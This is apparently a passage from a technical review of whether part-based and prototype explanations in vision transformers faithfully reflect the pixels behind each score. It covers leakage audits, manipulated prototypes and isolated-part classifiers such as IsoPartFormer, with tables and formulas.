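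| Heatmap method | ViT | ViT, smoothed | DeiT | DeiT, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Attention rollout | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Kurek and colleagues reproduced the main result, that smoothing improves Transformer Attribution. Hu and colleagues had used this method, which combines attention with gradients and relevance scores. But smoothing made raw attention on DeiT worse, which counts against the claim that it can improve any method. The baselines also differed. For unsmoothed Grad-CAM on the attacked images, Hu and colleagues had reported an overlap of 0.58, while Kurek and colleagues got 0.42.

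Overlap with an object's outline doesn't measure how far a map moved under attack, and a model may rely on the background. Kurek and colleagues came closer to measuring faithfulness in a second experiment, where they masked pixels in order of the importance each method assigned them and measured how accuracy changed on 4,000 images. The methods ranked in the same order as in the original paper, and smoothing improved Transformer Attribution, but the strength of the attack mattered less.

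Kurek and colleagues found a counterexample to one of the theorems, which was supposed to guarantee that small changes leave the predicted class the same. They also judged the proof of another theorem, on when smoothing makes attention faithful, to be insufficient. They offer revised versions of both.

Kurek and colleagues reject the claim that the method is efficient enough for large-scale use, because smoothing increased the running time more than tenfold in some cases. They built on public code, but most of the original experiment scripts were missing, so they had to make assumptions about the set-up. The original team told them that its public code was outdated but never supplied the newer version, which may account for some of the differences in the baselines. They did not attempt the original experiments on the COCO and Cityscapes datasets because they lacked trained models, scripts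 and computing power.

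## Do highlighted parts contain the evidence the model uses?

Prototype models, class-specific attention and concept transformers all explain a decision by pointing to evidence in particular parts of an image. Some of that evidence may come from elsewhere in the image. Researchers questioned such explanations even when prototype models were still convolutional, and in 2026 two teams measured the problem in transformers.

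### Early warnings

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. They found exceptions in both directions.

In one experiment, researchers took bird photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and searched for faint noise that would move a prototype's match to a different part of the image. The noise could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. In one photograph, ProtoPNet had matched a head prototype to the bird's head. With the noise added, it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with higher similarity than for the real head, and still predicted the same species.

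The other experiment involved no attacker. The researchers trained ProtoPNet on CUB after applying heavy JPEG compression to the images of half the species, as might happen if the photographs came from different sources. When they tested it on uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarities dropped sharply, although the pictures looked almost the same to a person. The network had learned to rely on compression artefacts, but its explanations still showed boxes around plausible parts of birds. Hoffmann and colleagues called for caution rather than for abandoning prototypes.

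Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether the pixels inside the box produce the similarity. ProtoPNet computes its similarity map near the end of the network, where each cell already depends on a large area of the image. The researchers changed only pixels outside the box, choosing changes that would lower the prototype's similarity the most. These changes would have no effect if all the evidence came from inside the box, but in one example the similarity fell by 75%.

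They call this problem spatial misalignment. To reduce it, they passed each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted area blanked out, and penalised differences between the two similarity maps. This, combined with random masking of the training images, made the explanations more robust in all four models they tested, but the second pass lengthened training by about 40%. Their benchmark tests the worst case, so it shows that outside pixels can change a similarity but doesn't measure how much they contribute to an ordinary decision.

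### Encoding each region alone

Tomczyk and colleagues tested transformers by preventing the leakage. Their isolation audit runs the patches of each highlighted region through the whole network with the class and register tokens but no other patch tokens. The audit keeps each model's own regions and its rule for combining them. For most of the prototype models, the regions are the patches that match the predicted class's prototypes. For PDiscoFormer, the regions are the object parts it learns to identify.

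If the tokens in a region mainly described that region, isolation would barely affect accuracy. The table shows what happened on CUB, where the ProtoPNet has a ViT backbone:

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Regions isolated (%) | Isolated and retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
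| Zhu and colleagues' model | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 |

ProtoViT's accuracy fell almost to 0.5%, the rate expected from guessing among 200 species. For the last column, the researchers retrained each model's last four blocks and classification layers on isolated regions. PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy. Part of this recovery may come from retraining the blocks at all, since the model's original training keeps the backbone frozen. On an aircraft dataset, the retrained PDiscoFormer reached 84.7% under isolation, while the original model reached only 50.6% with full attention.

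The effect also depends on the task. The accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' model fell from 94.2% to 1.9% on a dataset of car models, but only from 99.7% to 95.0% on STL-10, which has ten broad classes. A fragment of an image is often enough to tell a ship from an aircraft, but not to tell two similar cars apart.

### Removing parts from the photograph

Tomczyk and colleagues also measured leakage by editing the pixels and leaving the network as it was. Let eₙ be the evidence that a model assigns to part n in the original image. They ran the model on one copy of the image with all the other parts removed, where part n gets evidence aₙ, and on another with only part n removed, where it gets bₙ. They then computed two quantities:

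$$\text{conflation}=\frac{\sum_n |a_n-e_n|}{\sum_n |e_n|}\qquad \text{retained evidence}=\frac{\sum_n |b_n|}{\sum_n |e_n|}$$

Cross-part conflation is how much the evidence for a part changes when the other parts disappear. Retained evidence is how much the model still assigns to a part after the part itself has disappeared. Suppose a model uses only a head and a wing:

| Photograph | Evidence for the head | Evidence for the wing |
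|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 |
| Wing painted grey | 4.5 | 3 |
| Head painted grey | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Painting the wing grey changes the head's evidence by 1.5, and painting the head grey changes the wing's by 0.5, so conflation is 2/10, or 20%. The head still provides 5.5 when it is grey, and the wing still provides 3, so the model retains 8.5/10, or 85%, of the evidence. The researchers measured similar percentages for Zhu and colleagues' model when they used the average colour as the fill.

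They ran the test on 200 CUB photographs with three ways of removing a part: the average colour, a blurred copy or noise. The ranges below cover all three:

| Model | Conflation (%) | Retained evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 47–52 | 76–87 |
| ProtoPFormer | 31–39 | 62–86 |
| ProtoViT | 9–11 | 77–88 |
| PDiscoFormer | 21–43 | 63–108 |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 8–21 | 80–97 |

With blurring, PDiscoFormer assigned slightly more evidence to the missing parts than to the real ones. ProtoViT had low conflation even though isolation hurt it most. This is probably because its regions cover only 16% of the image on average, so removing the other regions leaves most of the image intact.

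Some of the retained evidence may not be leakage, since a blurred wing keeps its colour and a grey patch can still slightly resemble a prototype. The researchers' own classifier, IsoPartFormer, encodes each part separately, and it retained 6% of the evidence with the average colour and 19% with blurring. The same classifier trained with full attention on the same parts retained 86% and 95%, so attention accounts for most of the evidence retained by the full-attention version.

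The researchers also removed parts one at a time and compared the effects with the contributions stated in each model's explanations. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, ranged from 0.11 for ProtoViT to 0.34 for PDiscoFormer. Removing parts in order of claimed importance still lowered the score faster than removing them in random order, so the explanations contained some information about which parts the models depended on, but not much.

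Overlap between groups of patches, as well as leakage, can lead to a low correlation. SOP (Sum-of-Parts), a classifier that already encodes its groups separately, scored only 0.04. Its groups overlap almost completely, so removing one also removes most of the patches in the others, and the effects of removing different groups probably differ too little to rank.

### Does isolation itself cause the collapse?

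A network trained on whole photographs might fail on an isolated wing because its training included no such images, even if the wing's token normally describes only the wing. Tomczyk and colleagues ran several controls to test this and other objections.

They first treated the whole image as one isolated region. ProtoPNet, ProtoViT and Zhu and colleagues' model kept their original accuracy, ProtoPFormer lost half a point, and PDiscoFormer lost 1.2 points because the audit gives its parts hard edges. The procedure itself therefore reduces accuracy very little.

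The audit isolates a region by deleting the other tokens from the sequence. The researchers also tried keeping all the regions in one sequence with a block-diagonal mask, which lets patches attend only within their own region. PDiscoFormer and Zhu and colleagues' model had exactly the same accuracy with either method, about 56%, so the collapse in accuracy doesn't depend on how the regions are isolated.

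The test is especially hard for ProtoViT because each of its regions covers only a few patches. When the researchers gave it the six larger bird parts that IsoPartFormer uses, its accuracy after retraining rose from 15.4% to 44.8%. A version trained on photographs cropped to the bird reached 68.6%. Region size therefore explains much of the drop in accuracy, but the two versions were still 38 and 18 points less accurate than they were with full attention.

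The researchers also merged each model's regions step by step. Zhu and colleagues' model reached 87.8% accuracy with all its regions merged into one, but its accuracy fell steadily to 56.5% as the number of regions rose to five. The merged region excludes the background, so most of the evidence must be on the bird, and accuracy falls mainly because the separated parts can no longer exchange information. ProtoViT reached only 22.3% with all its regions merged, so it also depends on patches that its explanation never highlights.

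The accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' model fell to 64.3% when the same patches were divided into five compact chunks without regard to the model's parts. Much of the loss therefore comes from dividing the image at all, which is equally consistent with leakage and with the objection that the inputs are unfamiliar to the model.

Retraining best answers that objection because it lets a model get used to fragments. Most retrained models recovered only part of their accuracy. Retraining four blocks of Zhu and colleagues' model gave 80.3% accuracy, but retraining all twelve gave 76.8% because the model overfitted the training images. Isolated parts can still support accurate classification, since SOP's accuracy didn't collapse and IsoPartFormer's exceeded 90%. But a design made for full attention may be hard to adapt with about 6,000 training images, though better training might recover more accuracy.

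Tomczyk and colleagues warn against reading the loss of accuracy as the share of the decision that depends on leaked information. The controls show that these models depend on information passing between regions. The pixel measurements are better evidence of how much of a part's score comes from elsewhere in the image, because they leave the network's attention intact.

When the researchers gave Zhu and colleagues' model a much larger DINOv2 backbone, it identified the species in only 9.3% of 300 test images from the patches it had labelled as the bird, but in 90.0% from the patches it had labelled as background. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that the larger backbone places its evidence in background tokens. But each set of patches was encoded alone, so the background tokens could contain only what their own pixels showed, and branches and sky could hardly distinguish 200 species that well.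 It seems more likely that the model had labelled much of the bird as background. Under either interpretation, the explanation points to the wrong region.

### Metonymy

Aniraj and colleagues studied pretrained ViTs directly, without a prototype model on top. They use "metonymy" to describe a part token that has come to represent the whole object. The term is borrowed from rhetoric, where it means naming a thing by something associated with it, as when "the crown" means the monarchy.

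They divided each bird into parts, averaged the tokens in each part and trained linear classifiers to predict attributes such as bill shape and wing colour. They then measured part specificity, which is how much better an attribute can be predicted from its own part than from the other parts. If head tokens predict head attributes with a precision of 0.60 and the other parts' tokens predict them with a precision of 0.58, the specificity is 0.02.

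Low specificity could result from real correlations between parts, since a bird with a black head often has black wings. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement with early masking, which restricts attention to a single part from the first block onwards. This prevents leakage but preserves the real correlations. With DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, specificity rose from 0.019 to 0.070 on CUB and from 0.036 to 0.266 on a dataset of faces, where attributes such as wearing a hat and smiling are less closely related.

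Early masking multiplied specificity by 1.2 to 3.7 on CUB, depending on the backbone, and by 4 to 15 on faces. Training methods meant to keep tokens local helped only a little. Information therefore leaked between parts even without prototypes or class queries, although how much depends on the backbone and the data.

Aniraj and colleagues also tested RAD DINO, a ViT trained on chest X-rays. They recorded how often the part that gave a medical finding its highest score overlapped the area radiologists had outlined. Early masking raised the average from 53% to 62%. The rate rose from 40% to 90% for a collapsed lung but fell from 43% to 36% for lung lesions. This is weaker evidence than the attribute tests, because any overlap, however small, counted as a success, and the improvement wasn't consistent across findings.

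### Patch tokens that highlight the background

Even tokens on an object can fail to favour the object's class. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) applied the classification heads of many pretrained ViTs to individual patch tokens. For each image, they compared the correct class's average score on the object with its average on the background.

In the standard ViT-Base, the object scored higher than the background in 98.4% of images. In DeiT-Small, a ViT with a different training recipe, the object scored higher in only 1.4%, so a map of the token scores would almost always highlight the background. DeiT-Small still classified images accurately. The background also usually scored higher in every tested model from the CLIP family, which is trained to match images with captions.

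Schaffer and colleagues proved that this can happen without loss of accuracy. They showed that, for a simple classification task, a one-layer transformer can implement the best possible rule with infinitely many sets of weights. Some of these give higher scores to the object and others to the background. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee readable patch tokens.

A prototype model doesn't necessarily have this problem, because it trains its own layer on the patch tokens and often adjusts the backbone too. But the risk isn't remote, since the backbones researchers use for ProtoViT include DeiT-Small and DeiT-Tiny, which are similarly inverted.

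### Recognising birds with car prototypes

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested whether a prototype model's accuracy depends on what its prototypes show. They trained ProtoViT on CUB, replaced each bird prototype with the most similar group of patches from photographs of cars, and then fine-tuned the model. Accuracy on birds fell only from 87.2% to 85.7% with the best backbone, but from 84.5% to 77.8% with the smallest.

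The manipulated model correctly identified a least auklet, and its explanation matched the bird's eye to a car's headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes matched black wings to black car doors. Baniecki and Biecek warn that people readily find reasons why two patches look alike, and that this confirmation bias can make an explanation seem more meaningful than it is.

The final layer can probably separate the species because similarities to 2,000 varied reference vectors describe an image well enough, whatever the vectors represent. Good accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the prototypes represent what they appear to, although the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary ProtoViT compares birds with cars. A user would probably notice a whole car in an explanation but might miss a subtler substitution. When Baniecki and Biecek substituted birds of species not found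 in CUB, accuracy with the best backbone was 85.6%.

This manipulation relies on projection, the step that replaces prototypes with patches from training images. PIP-Net, a convolutional prototype model, has no such step, but Baniecki and Biecek attacked it by training it to change its diagnosis of a skin lesion whenever a small pattern appeared in a corner of the image, while keeping its explanation close to the original. The attacks changed the prediction for about 85% of the images with the pattern. They required access to the model and its training, so they show what a dishonest developer could hide rather than what normally happens.

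### Consistent parts

Papers on prototype models often support their explanations with two scores from *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022). Both scores use CUB's annotations, which mark the positions of 15 body parts, such as the eyes and the breast.

To compute the scores, Huang and colleagues draw a box of 72 × 72 pixels around the point where a prototype matches best and list the body parts inside it. A prototype is consistent if the same body part falls inside its box in at least 80% of the test images of its class. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that are consistent. The stability score is the percentage of cases in which the list of body parts stays the same after the researchers add random noise to the image.

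Across five convolutional backbones, only 15% to 32% of the original ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, so most did not correspond to a fixed body part. An explanation that labels such a prototype "wing" would often be wrong.

But both scores measure where a prototype matches, not where its evidence comes from. A prototype that always matches the token at the beak gets the highest consistency score even if that token summarizes the whole bird. Models without built-in explanations can also score well. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks (2024)* uses a post hoc method and reports higher consistency than earlier prototype networks on four convolutional backbones.

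Tomczyk and colleagues computed both scores for the transformers in their audit, which makes it possible to compare them with the removal test:

| Model | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Rank correlation with the effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2.5 | 54.6 | 0.17 |
| ProtoPFormer | 23.4 | 68.0 | 0.14 |
| ProtoViT | 30.0 | 71.5 | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 49.2 | 70.9 | 0.34 |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 63.0 | 79.3 | 0.23 |

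ProtoViT is twelve times as consistent as ProtoPNet, but the contributions it assigns to parts predict the effect of removing them slightly less well than ProtoPNet's do. Zhu and colleagues' model has the most consistent and stable parts of the five models, but it retains at least 80% of a part's evidence after that part is removed.

An inconsistent prototype can also be faithful. A prototype that responds to yellow feathers might match one bird's wing and another's tail, and get its evidence from exactly those feathers each time. It would fail the consistency test because CUB's annotations mark body parts, while the model may have learned to recognise a colour.

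## How can each score be tied to the pixels it is credited to?

Designers have tried two ways of tying a score to the region it is credited to. One lets the patches exchange information as usual, then traces each score back through the network to the pixels. The other restricts the exchange so that, for example, only the patches on a bird's head can affect the score credited to the head.

### Tracing concepts through B-cos layers

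The contribution map of a B-cos network shows which pixels add to a logit, but not what the network recognised in them. *FaCT* fills this in. It takes a trained B-cos network, leaves its weights fixed and inserts a sparse autoencoder at one or more layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a feature vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry here is a concept that all classes share, and the dictionary holds 8,192 or 16,384 of them. For the feature vector F at one location, the autoencoder computes

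$$u = \text{TopK}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(WF)\bigr), \qquad \breve{F} = V^T u$$

where u holds the concept activations and the rows of V are the dictionary entries. TopK keeps only the largest activations, usually 8, 16 or 32 of them, and sets the rest to zero. The later layers receive F̆ in place of F, so whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct cannot affect the logit. Post hoc concept methods, by contrast, describe the features of a finished network that never uses the concepts to decide.

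The autoencoder has no bias terms, and ReLU and TopK only multiply each activation by 1 or 0, so the network stays dynamic linear. Each logit is therefore an exact sum of concept contributions, and each concept's activation is an exact sum of pixel contributions. Suppose a "wheel" concept has an activation of 3 and a "yellow" concept has an activation of 2, and the later layers multiply them by 1.5 and 0.5. The logit for "school bus" is then 5.5, of which the wheel concept contributes 4.5. The wheel activation of 3 might split into 2.6 from pixels on the wheel and 0.4 from pixels on the road.

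In a transformer, these pixel maps can reveal leakage but don't prevent it. Like other B-cos maps, they hold the attention weights fixed, so they omit a pixel's effect on those weights. They also omit its effect on which concepts TopK keeps, since a pixel that strengthens one concept can push another out of the top 32.

Shared concepts can help explain mistakes. In one case, a convolutional version classified a photograph of basketball players as volleyball. Concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits, but the ordinary B-cos maps did not make this clear.

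*FaCT* reports a loss of less than 3% in ImageNet accuracy compared with the original B-cos networks. That comparison included a small B-cos ViT with a convolutional stem, but the tests of whether the explanations are correct used only convolutional networks. In one test, the researchers deleted concepts in order of their contribution, and the logit fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by either of two older measures of importance. Some of the steepest drops came from deleting a few concepts that were active in every image and probably stored average features. When the researchers protected those concepts from deletion, ordering by contribution still lowered the logit fastest.

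In another test, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable the concepts were. For early-layer concepts that were hard to recognise from example photographs alone, adding the pixel maps raised the rating by about half a point out of five.

The researchers also tested the ViT for consistency, meaning whether a concept stands for the same thing in different images. They averaged DINOv2 features over the area highlighted by a concept's map, compared the averages between images and subtracted the score of random maps. The score rose from 0.09 for a ResNet-50's own channels to 0.37 for the concepts, and the ViT's score also improved.

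This may overstate the gain. Random maps score almost zero over the whole dataset, but they score about 0.40 when all the images show the same class because DINOv2 features are similar within a class. A shared concept that responds to only one class could therefore score about 0.40 even if its maps highlighted random places.

### Comparing an image with training photographs

*SIC* traces a similarity score in the same way, but it compares whole images instead of patches. A B-cos network turns the image into a vector f of 128 numbers, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Each class has three support vectors, which are the vectors of real training images. To choose them, the model sorts the class's training images into three clusters and takes the image nearest to the centre of each. The logit for class c is

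$$\mu_c = b + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \text{sim}(f, v_i^c)$$

where b is a fixed constant and T sets the scale. The similarity is itself a B-cos transform, with the support vector as the weights, so at B = 2 it equals the length of f times the squared cosine. If f has length 60, T is 10 and the cosines are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the three photographs add 4.86, 3.84 and 0.54 to the logit. None of the vectors has negative entries, so a support photograph can't lower a logit.

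The user sees these three scores, a map of the pixels in the new image that produced them, and, for each training photograph, a map of the pixels that formed its support vector. ProtoPNet also shows a training patch, but it relies on the assumption that the patch's pixels produced the prototype.

The maps of the training photographs can reveal when a model relies on odd cues. One model gave a cat a low score when only one of the cat's eyes was visible, and the model's support maps for cats were strongest at the eyes. A support photograph for "TV/monitor" also had strong contributions from a keyboard, which suggests that the model had learned to associate the two.

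Those examples come from a convolutional network. The only transformer in the experiments was a hybrid ViT trained on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs that can each have several labels. It reached 96.72% accuracy, compared with 96.35% for an ordinary version and 96.79% for a plain B-cos version, so the comparison with support images barely affected accuracy.

A ResNet-50 version was tested more directly for faithfulness, on synthetic birds with removable parts. It scored 0.72 out of 1 for how well the importance of the parts matched the effect of removing them, compared with 0.69 for a plain B-cos network and 0.24 for ProtoPNet. This is good evidence that tracing through B-cos layers is faithful in convolutional networks, which have no attention weights for the map to hold fixed.

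### PDiscoFormer's parts and the two-stage repair

The other approach controls what information can affect each score. It builds on PDiscoFormer, which divides every image into K parts and a background. PDiscoFormer learns the parts from class labels and general assumptions about what parts are like, without part annotations. All classes share the parts, so part 3 might be the wing on every bird. Each part has a learned prototype, and training pushes the prototypes to differ.

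For each patch token, PDiscoFormer computes one weight per part. These weights add up to 1, and training pushes one of them close to 1. For each part, the model takes a weighted average of the tokens and computes class scores from it. It then averages the scores over the parts.

*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two leaks in this design by the same team. The model applies its weights only after the tokens have exchanged information. The weights are also soft, so background tokens never get a weight of exactly zero. If 100 background tokens each have a weight of 0.01 in the head, together they count as much as one token that belongs entirely to the head.

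Their repair, iFAM (Inherently Faithful Attention Maps), uses two ViTs. The first sees the whole image and finds parts with PDiscoFormer's method. The model then rounds the weights to 0 or 1 and merges all the foreground parts into one mask. The second ViT classifies the image, with this attention in every block:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{D}} + M\right)V$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and D is the length of a query. The entry of M for two patches is 0 if the mask includes both and −∞ otherwise. The softmax turns −∞ into a weight of exactly zero, so selected patches receive no information from the background, even in the first block. Rounding would normally stop the gradient from reaching the first ViT, so training uses the rounded mask to compute the output and the soft weights to compute the gradient.

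iFAM reaches 90.1% accuracy on CUB with four parts, 90.6% with 16, and 84.3% on ImageNet. The more telling test places CUB's birds against unfamiliar and misleading backgrounds. There iFAM with four parts got 86.1% right and PDiscoFormer 76.0%. A version with soft masks in the second ViT reached 85.7%, so most of PDiscoFormer's weakness came from masking too late. Hard masks added little accuracy, but the guarantee depends on them.

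That guarantee only separates the object from the background. The second ViT still freely mixes information between patches of the head and the wing, so the explanation is a single mask that can't show how much the beak contributed.

The mask can also include the wrong things. In a dataset of cats and dogs where the cats were mostly indoors, one of iFAM's eight parts picked up indoor surroundings. Because each part corresponds to the same thing in every image, the researchers could identify this one by inspection and drop it from all of them. This raised accuracy on the hardest group of images from 78.8% to 81.7%. In chest X-rays, dropping a part that often contained drainage tubes raised a measure of how well the model ranked the hardest group from 65.9% to 67.3%, but lowered the same measure over all images from 92.1% to 90.6%.

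The first ViT could also pass on the answer through the shape of the mask, which is harder to notice. For example, it could recognise the bird, then keep a patch on the left for cardinals and one on the right for tanagers. The second ViT could then name the species from the patch's position, without using what the patch shows. Aniraj and colleagues note that earlier models with a selector and a predictor had this weakness when only the classification loss trained the selector. iFAM's extra losses are meant to discourage this by encouraging the selected regions to look like object parts. Without these losses, and with a single part, accuracy on the misleading backgrounds fell to 80.2%.

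### Adding up patches or groups

A model needs a separate score for the beak to show how much it contributed. Tomczyk and colleagues point to a transformer by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) that expresses each logit as an exact sum of contributions, one from each patch. Patches are small and precise, but the patch in row 3, column 5 may show a beak in one photograph and sky in the next, so a user can't find out how beaks generally affect the model's output.

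As with B-cos maps, an exact sum is not enough to tie each patch's score to that patch's pixels. An ordinary ViT that averages its patch tokens and applies a linear classifier also gives an exact sum over patches, however much attention has mixed information between the tokens.

Sum-of-Parts (SOP), a model by You, Qu and colleagues (2025), learns groups of patches for each image, encodes each group separately and adds up the scores. Tomczyk and colleagues trained it with 20 groups and got 80.5% on CUB. The original method blanks the pixels outside a group but keeps their tokens, so the network still receives information about the group's shape and position. Accuracy fell to 75.5% when the researchers also removed those tokens, then rose to 87.9% after they retrained the model.

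With an average overlap of 97% between groups, however, the 20 scores describe nearly the same fifth of the image 20 times.

### How IsoPartFormer finds and encodes parts

Tomczyk and colleagues built IsoPartFormer, a classifier that combines separate encoding with parts that keep their meaning across images. Its main version uses a DINOv2 backbone with 40 blocks.

The system first separates the object from the background. It sorts patch features from 300 training images into clusters and treats a cluster as foreground if the class token attends to it in enough of those images. It then crops each photograph to the foreground and divides the foreground into six coarse parts. If qᵢ is the feature of patch i after a learned projection, and μₖ is the learned centre of part k, the patch's share in that part is

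$$a_{ki} = \frac{\exp(-\tau\|q_i-\mu_k\|^2)}{\sum_{k'}\exp(-\tau\|q_i-\mu_{k'}\|^2)}$$

where τ sets how sharply the parts compete, and the background has a centre of its own. Each coarse part divides its share among its own sub-parts, of which there are 16 in total. A patch with a share of 0.8 in the head might have 0.6 in the crown and 0.2 in the throat.

Training uses class labels but no part annotations. The system repeatedly takes 15 classes and classifies a few images by comparing the features and arrangement of their parts with averages for each class. Extra losses encourage confident part assignments and connected parts, and keep any one sub-part from dominating its parent part. After training, the system assigns each foreground patch to its most likely coarse part, and the classifier uses only these six coarse parts.

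Each part then passes through the ViT alone, with its own copies of the class and register tokens. The model shifts the position vectors so that every part sits at the centre of the grid. The first 36 blocks stay frozen, and training adapts the last four to isolated parts. The model then averages the resulting patch tokens to represent the part.

Some evidence may lie in a combination of parts, such as a black head with a white wing, so the model also encodes each of the 15 pairs of parts, called edges. It joins the two parts' tokens after the frozen blocks and runs them through the last four blocks together. The result affects only that pair's score, so the scores of the individual parts stay isolated.

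### Adding up the logit

Each class has a learned prototype for every part and every pair. The terms for part k and for the pair of parts u and v are

$$z_c^{(k)} = s\,w_k\bigl(\cos(f_k,P_{ck})-1\bigr), \qquad z_c^{(uv)} = \frac{s'}{|\mathcal{E}|}\bigl(\cos(f_{uv},Q_{c,uv})-1\bigr)$$

Here f is the description of the part or pair, P and Q are the prototypes, and wₖ is the share of the object that part k covers. |𝓔| is the number of pairs, and s and s′ are learned scales. The logit is the sum of all the terms.

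A perfect match gives zero and anything else gives a negative number, so a term only becomes informative next to the same term for another class. Suppose a bird has two parts, a head that covers 30% of it and a body that covers 70%, and both scales are 20:

| Term | Cosine, cardinal | Cosine, tanager | Term, cardinal | Term, tanager | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.6 | −3.0 | 2.4 |
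| Body | 0.80 | 0.80 | −2.8 | −2.8 | 0 |
| Head and body together | 0.85 | 0.70 | −3.0 | −6.0 | 3.0 |
| Logit | | | −6.4 | −11.8 | 5.4 |

The body has a large negative term for the cardinal but does not help distinguish the two species. IsoPartFormer's explanations therefore show the differences between the predicted class and the average of the next three. They also show the user the most similar parts from training images of the predicted class. An extra loss trains every term to predict the class on its own, which discourages the model from relying mostly on one part.

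### Do the claimed contributions predict what happens?

IsoPartFormer's cross-part conflation was exactly zero, meaning that removing the other parts never changed a part's evidence. Isolation guarantees this as long as the division into parts stays the same, so the test mainly confirms that the code implements the design correctly. The same model trained with full attention had 12–21% conflation, depending on how the researchers removed the parts.

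For the removal test, Tomczyk and colleagues credited each part with its own term and half of every pair term that includes it. These contributions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effects of removing the parts, while none of the earlier models they tested exceeded 0.34.

Much of this follows from arithmetic. If a bird has all six parts, removing part u also removes five of the 15 pairs. The model then divides by 10 instead of 15, which makes each remaining pair term half as large again. The logit therefore falls by

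$$\Delta_u = z_u + \sum_{e\ni u} z_e - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{e\not\ni u} z_e$$

where the first sum covers the pairs that include u and the second covers the rest. Nothing else changes, because no other term ever had access to part u. On 500 test images, the general version of this formula predicted the effect of removal to within 0.015, while the average effect was 2.7. An ordinary transformer has no such formula, because removing a part also redistributes attention.

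The 0.94 correlation comes from a test that deletes a part's tokens. In a harder test, which paints over the part's pixels but keeps its tokens, the correlation was 0.90. The version with full attention scored 0.31 with the same parts, so the improvement comes from isolating them.

In a more intuitive test, the researchers replaced one part's tokens with those of the same part from a photograph of the second most likely species. They did this 1,040 times, using only the terms for single parts. Exchanging one term in the original explanation correctly predicted every new decision. With full attention, it predicted 84%, and the swapped part still favoured the original species 86% of the time because the network encoded it in the context of the original bird.

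With the complete model, a Brewer's blackbird became a red-winged blackbird when it received that species' wing, which has a red shoulder patch.

### What each component adds

The ablation on CUB starts with a frozen backbone, full attention and six parts without sub-parts, then adds one component at a time. The last column gives the rank correlation between the claimed contributions and the effects of removing the parts.

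| Version | Accuracy (%) | Conflation (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, frozen backbone | 89.9 | 8.2 | 0.53 |
| With isolation | 89.2 | 0 | 0.85 |
| With sub-parts | 89.2 | 0 | 0.85 |
| With pairs | 90.0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| With isolated fine-tuning | 91.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| All components, but full attention | 92.6 | 20.4 | 0.31 |

Isolation initially lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Fine-tuning then raised it by more than that, but the same fine-tuning with full attention gave slightly higher accuracy and far more leakage. With full attention, the network learns to put more information from the rest of the bird into each part.

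The case for the sub-parts is weaker. The researchers report that using sub-parts brings the division of the bird closer to its annotated anatomy, raising a measure of agreement from 60.0 to 68.6. But the first score is for six parts and the second is for 16 sub-parts, which the classifier doesn't use. Agreement for the six coarse parts it does use fell slightly, to 56.8.

The pairs helped most on the quarter of images with the most ambiguous parts, where accuracy rose by 2.9 points. They seem to work by combining the appearance of two parts rather than through attention between them, since accuracy on CUB stayed at 91.8% when the researchers stopped the two parts of each pair from attending to each other. The pair terms could then be computed from the separately encoded parts with less computation.

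The model was slightly less accurate when its explanations were finer. It reached 92.5% with three parts and 90.9% with 12, probably because small parts contain less evidence on their own.

### What the guarantee leaves out

IsoPartFormer's guarantee applies only after the system has chosen the crop, the mask and the parts, and it uses the whole image to choose them. When the researchers painted over a part and reran the whole system on the edited photograph, the rank correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.62, and the crop moved in 42% of the edits. With full attention, the correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.06, so isolation still helped a good deal. But 0.62 is the more relevant figure for someone who edits a photograph and submits it again.

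The background can influence the decision by the same route. When the researchers swapped in the background of another photograph but kept the original crop and parts, the evidence for each part didn't change. When the system chose the crop and parts again, its prediction changed for 21.5% of the images, slightly more than the 18.5% for the version with full attention. Isolation therefore makes the classifier's terms independent of the background, but it doesn't make the complete system robust to it.

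Sometimes the mask selects the wrong thing. In 1.1% of CUB test images, it overlapped the bird's true outline by less than half, often because it included the feeder or flower a hummingbird was drinking from. In more varied photographs, it selected a sofa next to the labelled chair and a house behind the labelled street sign. On some cars, it left out the wheels. In such cases, the explanation correctly shows evidence from the selected region, but the region isn't the object the user asked about.

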